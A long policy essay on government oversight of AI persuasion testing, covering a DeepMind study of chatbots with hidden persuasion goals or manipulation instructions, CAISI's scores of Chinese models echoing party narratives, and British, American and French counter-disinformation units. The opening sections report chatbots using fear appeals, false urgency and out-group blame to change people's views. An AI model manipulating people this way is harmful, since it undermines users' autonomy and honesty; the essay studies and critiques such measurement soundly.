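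The paper reports its results as odds ratios, where 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards. In the policy studies, among people who had started on the other side, 232 switched to the chatbot's side when it had only a hidden goal and 276 didn't, so 46 percent switched. Among those who read the cards, 174 switched and 379 didn't, so 31 percent switched. The odds of switching were 0.84 (232/276) with the chatbot and 0.46 (174/379) with the cards, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.83.

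| Topic | Switched sides, chatbot told to manipulate | Switched sides, hidden goal only | Strengthened their view, chatbot told to manipulate | Strengthened their view, hidden goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Finance | 3.44 | 3.05 | 4.76 | 3.53 |
| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 | 1.04 | 0.73 |

The chatbot was very effective in finance and weak in health, where the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. The health cards posed as reviews by ordinary users and moved people more than the cards on other topics did, which may partly explain the chatbot's weak result. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very helpful.

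Effects on behaviour were smaller. In the policy studies, 39 percent of people signed the petition after talking to the chatbot that had only a hidden goal, compared with 34 percent after the cards. The increase in donations was too small to rule out chance.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it didn't. Yet the instructions did not significantly increase the number of people who changed their minds about a policy.

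In finance and health, the instructions did make a difference on some measures. In health, 55 percent of people switched sides when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, compared with 41 percent when it wasn't. The paper therefore concludes only that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy. This is reasonable but rests on limited evidence, because the researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations.

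Conversations in which the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting.

Even the efficacy scores depend on some arbitrary choices. The voter who goes from 45 to 55 counts as switching sides. If she had gone from 60 to 70, she wouldn't have counted, because the researchers recorded a stronger view only if someone covered at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone starting at 60 had to reach 80, while someone starting at 90 had only to reach 95. This rule isn't political, and anyone with the data can try another, but it prevents a direct comparison between DeepMind's figures and the average shifts in the *Science* study.

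A larger difficulty is that people don't agree on which replies are manipulative. The language model that did the labelling matched the experts' answers 95 percent of the time in clear cases, but it matched people's labels only 57 percent of the time on a harder set. The researchers also measured agreement on a small number of hard cases, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Experts and ordinary people scored −0.046, about the level of chance, and experts and the language model scored only 0.15.

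The wording of the categories makes some disagreement inevitable. The paper defines an appeal to fear as exaggerating a real danger or inventing one, so whoever applies the label has to know how big the danger really is. One policy in the study was police use of live facial recognition in public places. Supporters say it prevents serious crime, and opponents say it threatens privacy and freedom of assembly. A police force would probably think the opponents were exaggerating the danger, and a civil-liberties group would probably think the supporters were.

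Another of the eight techniques is casting doubt on information from other people or from institutions, such as the news media. A chatbot that questioned official claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 would have been using this technique, even though its doubts would have been correct. This is the category a security agency should be least trusted to apply, because the agency is often the institution people are doubting.

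The list also leaves out things that the paper's own definition seems to cover. Rational persuasion is supposed to have an open goal, and every chatbot in the study had a hidden one, but the eight techniques do not include hiding a goal or leaving out the other side's arguments. The experts DeepMind consulted had to choose something countable, and they may have chosen well, but the 8.8 percent rate covers only those eight techniques, not all manipulation.

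Results also varied between countries, and India differed significantly from Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. If an American agency tested how manipulative a chatbot is, its finding would therefore be weak evidence about the chatbot's effect on Indian voters.

### Scoring agreement with Beijing

In September 2025 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, ran a more political evaluation than either AISI or DeepMind had. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. Most of the tests covered skills such as programming, but one measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American ones.

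The test consisted of 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI built its private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, and may have drawn on earlier work by the State and Commerce Departments. In July 2025, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* reported that the two departments were already asking Chinese models a standard set of questions, in Chinese and English, to see how closely the answers matched the Chinese government's positions.

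*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 model matched misleading party talking points in 12 percent of its Chinese answers and 5 percent of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. An American using V3.1 in English would therefore have met these narratives roughly twice as often as with an American model, which sounds less alarming than the ratio of at least four to one in Chinese.

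To grade such answers, graders have to decide whether an answer matches a party talking point, which is fairly easy, and whether the talking point is inaccurate or misleading, which can be much harder. Some of what the party says is true. For example, the US has military bases near China, and the party likes to say so. If graders mark a model down for saying this, they penalize a true statement. If they don't, they need a rule for deciding when a true statement is misleading.

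CAISI also put its questions about China to American models, but it reported no test of any model on the American government's narratives. Such a test could have covered the Pentagon's covert campaign, which told Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. A model trained on social media could have learned that claim, and if an American model repeated it, CAISI's questions about Beijing's talking points would not detect it. The president's AI plan had told the centre to evaluate Chinese models, so its staff were doing their job, but the result measures one government's influence, not how propagandistic a model is in general.

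Politicians drew broader conclusions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that members of Congress also took up the finding about narratives.

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports, probably correctly, that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's "information guidance" from them. CEPA, an American think tank that studies Europe, describes an audit of six models using seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers were mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. A test that covered only Chinese narratives would probably have missed this.

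CAISI used the measure again in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with more questions and in four languages. This time it reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model agreed with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI called a high score "censorship", which is confusing, since a model can repeat a talking point without suppressing anything. To its credit, CAISI said that Kimi was relatively uncensored outside Chinese, even though this didn't support the case against Chinese AI.

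CAISI then left the measure out of at least two major evaluations. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber skills, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but published no narrative score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, covers skills, security and safeguards, and also has no narrative score. The reason isn't clear. The centre may have decided that the subject was outside its expertise, or its priorities may have moved to hacking. In either case, officials could add a political test to a model's evaluation and later drop it without needing anyone's permission.

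### Tests that change one thing at a time

Other researchers have studied political slant without first listing one country's falsehoods. In a *Nature* study described in Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026), researchers asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and in English and compared the answers. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus.

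The probable cause was the training data, which included a lot of Chinese state media. When the researchers trained an open American model on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese state, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time. They also compared languages for 37 countries and found that where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. By this measure, propaganda affects American models too, though there is no evidence that Beijing set out to influence them.

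Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, used a similar method to study refusals. It gave ten models the same requests for political criticism, changing only the country. On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump.

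These studies still involved political choices about which countries were free and whether one answer was more favourable than another. But the researchers didn't have to decide what was true about Taiwan or what a fair flyer about Trump would contain. They only had to show that a model treated two similar cases differently, which readers on either side can check.

The same method would work for persuasion. Testers could have a chatbot argue for the alliance with half the volunteers and against it with the other half, under otherwise identical instructions, and report how much each group's opinions changed. They could also report whether people signed a petition, whether the chatbot disclosed who was paying for it, and how many of its checkable claims were false. Testers can do all this without favouring a side, although they have to choose topics and volunteers, and they should publish those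 choices so that others can try different ones.

Testers would still have no neutral way to decide that a warning was exaggerated, that a selection of facts was unfair, or that ten points was too many. They also couldn't determine by experiment which harms are significant or whose propaganda to look for. A legislature could settle some of these questions openly. When labeling replies, testers could at least use graders who support the alliance and graders who oppose it, and publish how often the two groups disagree. If both groups call a reply manipulative, it probably is. If only the alliance's supporters object to the replies that argue against joining, the test has mostly measured the graders' politics.

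## How British and American counter-disinformation units used their powers

Officials in British and American counter-disinformation units were deciding which political posts were false or manipulative years before anyone tested chatbots for the same faults. Civil-liberties groups say the units started with foreign threats and ended up watching critics at home. The units' record supports part of that claim.

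People who argue about these units often confuse monitoring, flagging and coercion. Suppose an official reads a Facebook post that calls vaccine passports tyrannical. Copying it into a report for ministers is monitoring, which may make people warier of speaking but leaves the post up. Sending Facebook a link and suggesting that the post breaks its rules is flagging, which leaves the decision to Facebook. Telling Facebook to remove the post or face a new law is coercion, which makes the removal the government's own act. Some American courts say that strong enough encouragement does too.

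### Britain during the pandemic

The Counter Disinformation Unit started in 2019 in Britain's culture department, where it watched for false information around that year's elections. According to Big Brother Watch, it took its later form in March 2020, with instructions to "crack down" on "false coronavirus information online".

Counter-disinformation work in Britain came to cover British doctors because ministers decided that false information about a health crisis was a threat, and most people discussing it online in Britain were British. "Drift" is a slightly misleading word for this change, since analysts didn't gradually stretch a brief about Russian trolls.

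Big Brother Watch learned what the units had collected through freedom-of-information requests and subject access requests, in which people ask a public body for everything it holds about them. The documents show that Caroline Lucas, then a Green MP, appeared in an "Election Disinformation Report" for calling Boris Johnson, the prime minister, a liar. Officials also analysed critical comments by Keir Starmer, the Conservative MPs David Davis and Chris Green, academics at Oxford and University College London, and journalists including Peter Hitchens and Julia Hartley-Brewer. The comments covered topics including lockdown modelling, NATO and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Some MPs and journalists appeared in "vaccine hesitancy reports" because they opposed vaccine passports, which many people who support vaccines also oppose.

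These are documented cases of officials recording lawful criticism of the government, but they don't show how much of the units' work was like this. If a unit had written 10,000 entries about Russian accounts and 40 about British MPs, subject access requests would have turned up only the 40, because the people running the Russian accounts would not have filed requests.

The Counter Disinformation Unit monitored MPs, journalists and some of Big Brother Watch's staff. A separate team, the Rapid Response Unit, which closed in August 2022, monitored Davis and the Oxford professor Carl Heneghan, who had questioned the modelling behind the November 2020 lockdown. It also monitored Andy Burnham, then the mayor of Greater Manchester, who had complained that businesses weren't getting enough support.

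The army's information-warfare unit, the 77th Brigade, also took part. Big Brother Watch says the brigade's soldiers collected British citizens' tweets about Covid and passed them to central government, and a whistleblower told the group that the brigade was "monitoring the UK population". The Ministry of Defence has said that the brigade never "conducted any kind of action against British citizens". Both statements can be true if reading people's tweets doesn't count as action. The brigade's conduct is more relevant than the culture department's to deciding whether a military body such as the NSA should judge chatbots.

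The worst finding is Big Brother Watch's report that a counter-misinformation unit pressed the health department to attack newspapers over articles analysing Covid modelling, because it feared the articles would make people less willing to follow the rules. Accurate articles can also have that effect, so officials who object to an article for that reason are no longer judging whether it is true.

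### What the unit says it does

Responding to Big Brother Watch's report, ministers said in an answer published by Parallel Parliament that the Counter Disinformation Unit "does not monitor individuals". They said the unit looked at narratives and trends, that people's names might turn up incidentally, and that it took no action on anything from journalists or politicians.

All of this could be true even if Lucas is in the report. An analyst who searches for posts calling the prime minister a liar will find hers without searching for her by name. "No action" seems to mean that the unit didn't flag her post, and Big Brother Watch's findings about named politicians and journalists mostly concern monitoring. The documents contradict the impression that the unit left critics alone, but not the denial's literal wording.

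Big Brother Watch's *Government's secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) made the unit's internal policy public. Under this policy, analysts may read only public posts. They may not repeatedly search for the same person, though the same person may keep appearing in their searches. They need a minister's agreement to monitor a narrative over a sustained period, and they got it for Covid and Russia's war in Ukraine. That requirement should stop an analyst from pursuing a grudge, but it's a weak check on ministers because the monitored criticism is often about them.

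The unit flags content by sending the platform a link or describing a general trend, and the platform decides what to do, according to *National Security Online Information Team* (2024), a privacy notice from DSIT, the department that then ran the unit. The internal policy allows analysts to flag content that they consider harmful, that breaks the platform's rules, or that represents an emerging threat. Platforms ban a lot of speech that the law allows, so officials can flag legal posts. The policy exempts journalists, political parties and elected politicians, so if a retired nurse copied a sentence from her MP's post, the unit could flag her post but not the MP's.

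In June 2024 Big Brother Watch announced that the number of flags had fallen by 95 percent since it published its investigation in early 2023, and credited its campaign. The fall may well be real, and embarrassment may have contributed to it, but the years before 2023 included the worst of the pandemic, when the unit had far more to flag. Monthly figures would help separate the two explanations. If most of the fall came in early 2022, as Covid restrictions ended, the campaign deserves little credit. Big Brother Watch also calls the fall a drop in "censorship", which is too strong, because nobody is censored when a platform ignores a flag.

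Whatever caused the fall, the policy still allowed flagging, so officials could have started again in the next crisis.

### The 2024 riots

The British unit became the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT) in October 2023. A minister later said the new name "more accurately reflects the team's revised remit", according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025). Big Brother Watch found almost no mention of national security in the unit's policy, which also covered "public safety". In another answer on Parallel Parliament, from June 2025, the government listed the unit's subjects as threats from foreign states, risks to elections, and risks from AI and deepfakes.

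In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England. False claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and rioters attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. A unit responsible for public safety had good reason to monitor online posts.

A year later, the US House Judiciary Committee released emails that British officials had sent to TikTok during the riots. As Big Brother Watch and the British press reported, the emails showed that the unit was also monitoring complaints about "two-tier policing".

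The claim about the killer was false, and anyone could check it. The complaint about the police is a political opinion, and people are entitled to hold it even if it's wrong. It was also making some people angry enough to riot, so an official trying to predict the next riot would want to know how far it had spread. That is a much better reason to monitor the complaint than to flag it. Officials went somewhat beyond monitoring, since they were in touch with a platform, but the emails are weak evidence of coercion because they don't establish that TikTok removed anything it would otherwise have kept.

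Julia Lopez, the Conservatives' shadow technology secretary, called for an investigation into the unit, according to Big Brother Watch's *Conservative politicians demand investigation into Government spy unit* (2025). Her party had been in power when the unit monitored critics of lockdown. Officials recorded comments by Starmer, Burnham and rebellious Conservatives under the Conservative government, and a complaint popular on the right under Labour. The pattern suggests a bias towards whoever is in government, rather than the left or the right.

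### Where the unit is now

The unit was still operating in January 2026, when a minister described it in a letter in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026). Burnham, by then prime minister, abolished its department in July. *Machinery of Government changes* gives the culture department responsibility for mis- and disinformation but doesn't mention the unit, which has probably returned to the culture department, where it started.

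Martin (2026), in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*, reports that Burnham's planned National Centre for Information Defence could absorb work now spread over several departments. The Cabinet Office was leading the early planning, with intelligence agencies, police and social-media companies involved. Joe Devanny, of King's College London, said the result could be anything from "largely rebadging existing effort" to a serious rethink. In October, Pryce (2026), in *It's the Networks, Stupid*, supported the idea but wanted the government to settle the centre's precise role quickly. In December, Chatham House's *In the UK's fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) called the centre "vital" but said Britain should also make better use of what it already has.

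Burnham has himself appeared in one of these reports. His defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said the government is "not interested in policing domestic political dissent", according to Hurfurt. But the people who most want a stronger centre doubt that foreign and domestic speech can be separated. Williams-Dunning and colleagues quote an official review that called the division "almost completely irrelevant in dealing with this problem", because real British users and fake foreign ones spread the same material. If that's right, Streeting's promise will depend on what the centre's staff are allowed to do after reading British people's posts.

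### The Global Engagement Center

The State Department's Global Engagement Center had a clearly foreign remit. President Obama created it in 2016 to counter terrorist propaganda, and Congress soon extended its mission to propaganda from foreign states. The centre exposed Russian and Chinese campaigns, many of them aimed at audiences outside the United States. It also paid other organisations to study and counter such campaigns.

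One of the centre's payments, $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, caused much of the later trouble. The Index is a British group that tells advertisers which news sites are likely to carry disinformation, and it later listed several conservative American sites among the riskiest. In 2023 Texas and two right-leaning outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department, alleging that it had promoted tools that cost the outlets advertising money.

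The grant is documented, but the claim that officials used it to silence American outlets is an allegation, and the department said the money was for work abroad. Still, the case shows how an agency with a foreign remit can affect speech at home without anyone deciding to do so. A method for rating websites works as well on American sites as on foreign ones, and the government doesn't control how the group later uses it.

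A trial judge ruled against the State Department in a different lawsuit, which became Murthy v. Missouri, but the appeals court removed the department from the judge's order. The appeals court said department officials mostly taught platforms about foreign propaganda techniques and generally didn't flag content.

The centre, which had about 120 staff, closed in December 2024 because Congress hadn't renewed its legal authority. The State Department kept a smaller office going until April 2025, when the new secretary of state, Marco Rubio, closed that too and accused it of having censored Americans.

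### CISA and the forwarded reports

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) mainly helps defend civilian computer networks and other infrastructure, including voting systems. Its work on disinformation was a small part of what it did, but is the clearest case of a remit expanding. CISA's team began in 2018 as the Countering Foreign Influence Task Force. In 2021 the agency broadened the team's work to misinformation, disinformation and "malinformation" of any origin.

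CISA defined malinformation as information based on fact but used out of context to mislead, harm or manipulate. An official using that definition can object to an accurate post. Malinformation resembles the hardest case in AI testing, a chatbot that says only true things but selects them unfairly.

CISA's best-known practice was switchboarding. A county election official who saw a post with the wrong election date could report it to CISA, which forwarded the report to the platform. CISA did this until mid-2022, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). It typically told platforms that it would neither reward nor punish them for how they used the information.

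The American unit flagged posts, with an explicit statement that this wasn't coercion. Many of the posts were probably by Americans, since local officials were reporting what they saw about their own elections. A wrong polling date is a very good reason to flag a post, but a category such as malinformation can cover much more than polling dates.

In early 2025, under President Trump, CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave, and the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence.

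### What the Supreme Court decided

Missouri and Louisiana, later joined by five social-media users, sued dozens of federal officials in May 2022. They said the officials had pressured platforms to suppress posts about Covid and the 2020 election. A trial judge, Terry Doughty, found that the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and CISA had probably coerced or "significantly encouraged" platforms to suppress posts, and he ordered the officials to stop.

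An appeals court narrowed the order. It thought the White House and the FBI had probably both coerced and encouraged platforms, while the CDC and CISA had only encouraged them.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that none of the plaintiffs had standing to ask for the order. A federal court can't rule on the merits of a case without standing, so the Court didn't decide whether officials had censored anyone.

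To have standing, a plaintiff needs an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can put right. Because these plaintiffs wanted an order about the future, they had to show a substantial risk that at least one platform would soon restrict at least one plaintiff's posts in response to action by at least one of the officials they were suing. Past restrictions could help prove that risk only if a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed that plaintiff's posts on the topic.

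Most of the plaintiffs' examples didn't connect a platform's restrictions to government contact with that platform. Three plaintiffs were doctors who had criticised Covid policies. Platforms first restricted each doctor's posts in 2020, before the White House and the CDC were discussing such posts with those platforms. The doctors complained about LinkedIn, but there was no evidence that the White House had ever contacted it. Jim Hoft, who runs a news site called The Gateway Pundit, pointed to a CISA spreadsheet that mentioned one of the site's articles. A private group, the Election Integrity Partnership, had reported that article to Twitter, and the spreadsheet didn't record whether Twitter acted on the report.

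Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best case of the plaintiffs. But Facebook had started restricting her before almost all of its communications with the White House and the CDC. By the time she sued, officials were also contacting the platforms much less, so the court saw little risk that those contacts would lead to new restrictions on her.

The court accepted that officials had "played a role" in at least some of the platforms' decisions, but found that platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgment. It also thought that many of Doughty's findings were clearly wrong. For instance, after a White House official asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, Twitter told the official about a portal for reporting similar problems. Doughty had described this as a "streamlined process for censorship requests".

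Both sides have made the ruling sound more favourable to them than it was. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory* treats it as a defeat for conspiracy theories, though it concedes that the passage about platforms' own judgment isn't technically part of the holding. The Louisiana Attorney General quotes the dissenting judges, who called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional". According to National Review, the three dissenters considered the free speech question because they thought at least one plaintiff could sue. The majority did not decide that question and said it took no view on whether the appeals court had used the right test for coercion.

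Much of the strongest evidence of pressure concerned the White House rather than a counter-disinformation unit. One official, annoyed that Facebook hadn't removed a post, wrote, "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." White House staff also raised the possibility of changing competition law and the law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. CISA's promise not to punish anyone was less reassuring to platforms while the president's staff were making such statements.

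### The settlements

The case went back to Doughty, and the government still had to defend it. But on his first day back in office, Trump signed an order stating that the Biden administration had censored Americans, as the plaintiffs claimed. Two of the doctors who had sued left the case because they had joined the administration. One of them, Jay Bhattacharya, now ran the National Institutes of Health, which the plaintiffs had accused in the lawsuit.

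The two sides settled in March 2026, and Doughty approved the deal, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The *Consent Decree* from the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA for ten years from threatening platforms with punishment for leaving up protected speech. It also bars them from directing or vetoing a platform's decisions.

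The decree is narrow. It covers only posts by the plaintiffs, including officials of the two states, on five platforms (Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube). It doesn't bind the White House or the FBI. Officials may still say publicly that a post is wrong and give companies information that the companies are free to ignore. If an agency breaks the decree, the court can do little more than order it to retract what it said.

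In *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), Senator Eric Schmitt's office announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. The decree quotes Trump's order to that effect, but its terms bar anyone from treating it as evidence or an admission about any allegation in the case, except where the text explicitly says otherwise. No court tested the censorship claim after the Supreme Court's ruling, and a government that already agrees with the plaintiffs has little reason to contest it.

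In May 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced that it had settled a second case, Berenson v. Biden. A senior department official, again giving the new administration's opinion of the previous one, said that federal and state officials had encouraged censorship that suppressed "wide swaths of protected speech".

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of these units say that platforms rejected many of the flags. The Supreme Court's account partly supports this. Platforms told White House officials several times that a post broke no rules, though Facebook sometimes restricted such posts instead of removing them. Cowboy State Daily reports that Facebook's own filters also hindered officials at Wyoming's health department, who had trouble getting public-health messages past them.

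The Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers rather than a government unit, worked alongside CISA and sent platforms the same sort of report as CISA did. By its own count, platforms labelled, removed or otherwise restricted about 35 percent of the links it sent them during the 2020 election.

A refusal rate of about two-thirds is good evidence that platforms didn't simply obey, but weaker evidence that flagging was harmless. If a unit flags 1,000 links and platforms act on 350, the unit's effect is the number of those 350 that they would otherwise have left alone. That could be nearly all or nearly none, and nobody seems to have measured it.

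Defenders also say that closing the units left foreign operations less closely watched. Free Press, an American group that campaigns on media policy, argues that officials should be free, and sometimes encouraged, to give platforms facts about foreign interference. The settlement that the units' critics later accepted lets agencies keep sharing information, so the administration's closures went further than its terms.

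The American government certainly has fewer people doing this work now. In September 2025 the State Department also ended agreements with European governments to jointly counter Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation. It's harder to show that more campaigns now go unnoticed, partly because the people who would have counted them have lost their jobs.

Foreign propaganda campaigns have continued. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes how Russian and Iranian operations used ChatGPT and fake journalists to place propaganda in real news outlets. OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, and had not previously reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

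The campaigns reached real newspapers after the American units had closed, but OpenAI caught them using records of its own product that the Global Engagement Center wouldn't normally have had. However, OpenAI can't see operations that run on other companies' models, and it chooses what to publish. In the Doppelganger case, independent researchers noticed the campaign first, and the government mainly added evidence of who had given the orders. Closing the units has probably done more damage to identifying who is behind a campaign than to detecting one.

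### From posts to models

These units judged particular people's posts, often within hours and during a crisis. They didn't run experiments or assess what AI models could do, so their record is poor evidence about whether AISI's psychologists, who work with volunteers and control groups, would measure persuasion badly.

The history of these units is evidence about how officials choose their subjects. In Britain, ministers added Covid to the counter-disinformation unit's work. In the United States, CISA broadened the work of a team that had been set up to deal with foreign influence. Neither change required an analyst to break a rule. A government could widen an AI-testing programme in the same way, by asking during the next pandemic how persuasively chatbots argue against vaccine passports. Even if the experiment were excellent and the result accurate, it would help the government to treat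 one side of a political argument as a hazard.

Platforms' refusals offer much less reassurance about AI developers. Facebook could ignore a flag about one post with little risk. A developer that ignores an official's view of its chatbot may be risking a government contract, and the American government has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. Because the government has that much power over developers, the same polite message is closer to coercion when sent to them.

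A chatbot user would find it even harder to sue than Jill Hines did, because Hines knew that Facebook had restricted her. Someone who suspected that ChatGPT now argued less well against the government would have to show which official had pressed OpenAI and on what subject, that the pressure had changed the model, and that this was likely to happen again. The 2026 settlement wouldn't help, since it covers posts on five social-media platforms and doesn't cover chatbots. It bars CISA from threatening Facebook over Hines's posts, but CISA is now one of the three agencies building the classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The First Amendment still applies, but a user would have to get a court to hear the case.

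Big Brother Watch's method wouldn't work well either, because it depended on finding people's names in the files, and a test of a chatbot doesn't include the names of people who might have lost an argument because of it. Even for posts, the group's lawyers thought a challenge to the British unit's policy had almost no chance without a known victim. The ICO, Britain's information regulator, has also let the unit's department withhold parts of a report on national-security grounds.

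The break-up of DSIT put the people who test chatbots and the people who monitor posts in different departments. The Cabinet Office, which now houses AISI, is also leading the work on the National Centre for Information Defence. If the centre stays there, one department will again be responsible for both testing chatbots and monitoring posts, and this time the intelligence agencies are helping to decide how the centre will work.

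## Whether legal limits work: France and Romania

Britain's counter-disinformation unit worked under an internal policy that nobody outside government saw until campaigners published it. France set the limits on its own unit, Viginum, in a public decree. Viginum is part of the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister. It is not a spy agency, but it is close enough to the defence establishment to be a fair test of whether rules can make such a body acceptable. Romania is a harder case. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after reading notes from the country's security agencies.

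### Four conditions

The French government created Viginum in July 2021. The unit may call something "foreign digital interference" only if it meets four conditions, which Viginum (2025) lists in its activity report for 2024:

- A foreign state or other foreign body is involved, directly or indirectly.
- The spread of the material is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate, or somebody intends it to be.
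- The content is manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
- It could harm the nation's fundamental interests.

The decree also covers only "allegations or imputations of fact", as quoted in an Assemblée nationale record. A French voter's complaint that the police are unfair therefore falls outside the decree for three separate reasons: it is an opinion, it is the voter's own, and no foreigner is behind it.

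The conditions do seem to exclude some cases. In 2024 Viginum detected 259 cases of inauthentic activity and linked 174 of them to foreign interference. These counts aren't very exact, though. Marc-Antoine Brillant, then the head of Viginum, told members of parliament in April 2026 that it had found about 300 foreign operations in 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 68*, 2026).

The condition about false content is the weakest. Brillant said that about 80 percent of what these operations spread is true but exploited, and that only 20 percent of operations invent anything. Most cases must therefore qualify as misleading rather than false. An official who is allowed to object to misleading truths has nearly as much freedom as the American officials who worked on "malinformation".

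In practice Viginum relies more on how material spreads. Brillant wants other European countries to judge behaviour instead of content. He gives one example in which an American living in Russia had set up nearly 120 fake French local-news sites, filled mostly with harmless stories. Viginum reported them to Afnic, the body that manages French web addresses, and Afnic asked the owners to confirm who they were. In 99 percent of cases nobody answered, and Afnic suspended the sites without anyone having to decide whether an article was fair.

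This approach doesn't cover open influence. Nicolas Roche, who runs the SGDSN, told the hearing that Trump's movement engages in little digital interference in France because it campaigns openly. An account with 60 million followers doesn't need bots. Jérémie Iordanoff, a Green member, objected that the effect on public opinion is the same. He may be right, but a unit that could investigate open argument would be very hard to limit.

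### Wider data collection and an ethics committee

Until 2026, Viginum could collect only public content, and only from platforms with more than five million visitors a month in France. It published the list of 16 platforms, which included Facebook and a video-games forum. It could not enter closed groups, read private messages, or use facial or voice recognition, and it had to delete the collected data within four months.

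A new decree in early 2026 removed the five-million threshold and let Viginum keep data somewhat longer. Roche justified the change by saying that some operations start on tiny platforms, which he described as more closed than the large ones. It therefore matters more than before that Viginum stays out of private groups. According to Paquette (2026) in *Ingérences étrangères*, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu also decided in June to give the unit more resources.

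This was an expansion of powers, as in Britain and the United States, but it happened in public. The government had to get the agreement of the data-protection regulator, the Cnil, and also consulted the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The change let Viginum look in more places but, according to Roche, did not alter the definition of interference.

In exchange, the government strengthened the unit's ethics and scientific committee. At the end of 2024 the committee had eight members, including a judge from the Conseil d'État as chair, journalists from Le Monde and the news agency AFP, and a computer scientist. It receives all of Viginum's analyses, can make recommendations, and reports publicly each year. It now also supervises data collection more closely and publishes an opinion on the unit's annual report.

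Outsiders who see every finding are a real safeguard. But the committee is attached to the head of the SGDSN, whose unit it reviews, and it can recommend changes but not order them.

A government can also replace a decree without a vote in parliament, and a decree binds only the body it names. In mid-2025 Bruno Retailleau, then the interior minister and now a presidential candidate, had his staff work on a version of Viginum for his ministry, according to Intelligence Online's *La création avortée d'un Viginum du ministère de l'intérieur sous Bruno Retailleau* (2026). The plan failed, but Viginum's rules would not have stopped it.

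### The New Caledonia posts

One Viginum investigation concerned New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific where riots broke out in May 2024. On 15 and 16 May, accounts on X and Facebook accused the French police of killing pro-independence protesters. They shared a montage of a gunman and a dead protester, and repeatedly pasted the same text. In the first wave on X, 1,686 accounts posted 5,187 messages.

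Viginum linked the accounts to Azerbaijan. Many had Azerbaijani flags or posts in Azerbaijani, some named the country's ruling party in their profiles, and the first account to post used an email address connected to that party. Some had also joined an earlier campaign against the Paris Olympics. Other researchers can check most of this evidence and dispute what it shows, for instance by pointing out that a party's supporters may act without orders from the state.

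The French state had an obvious stake in posts about its own police. The four conditions let readers see that Viginum was objecting to a coordinated foreign network that used a doctored picture. A Paris newspaper investigating a police shooting would not meet those conditions.

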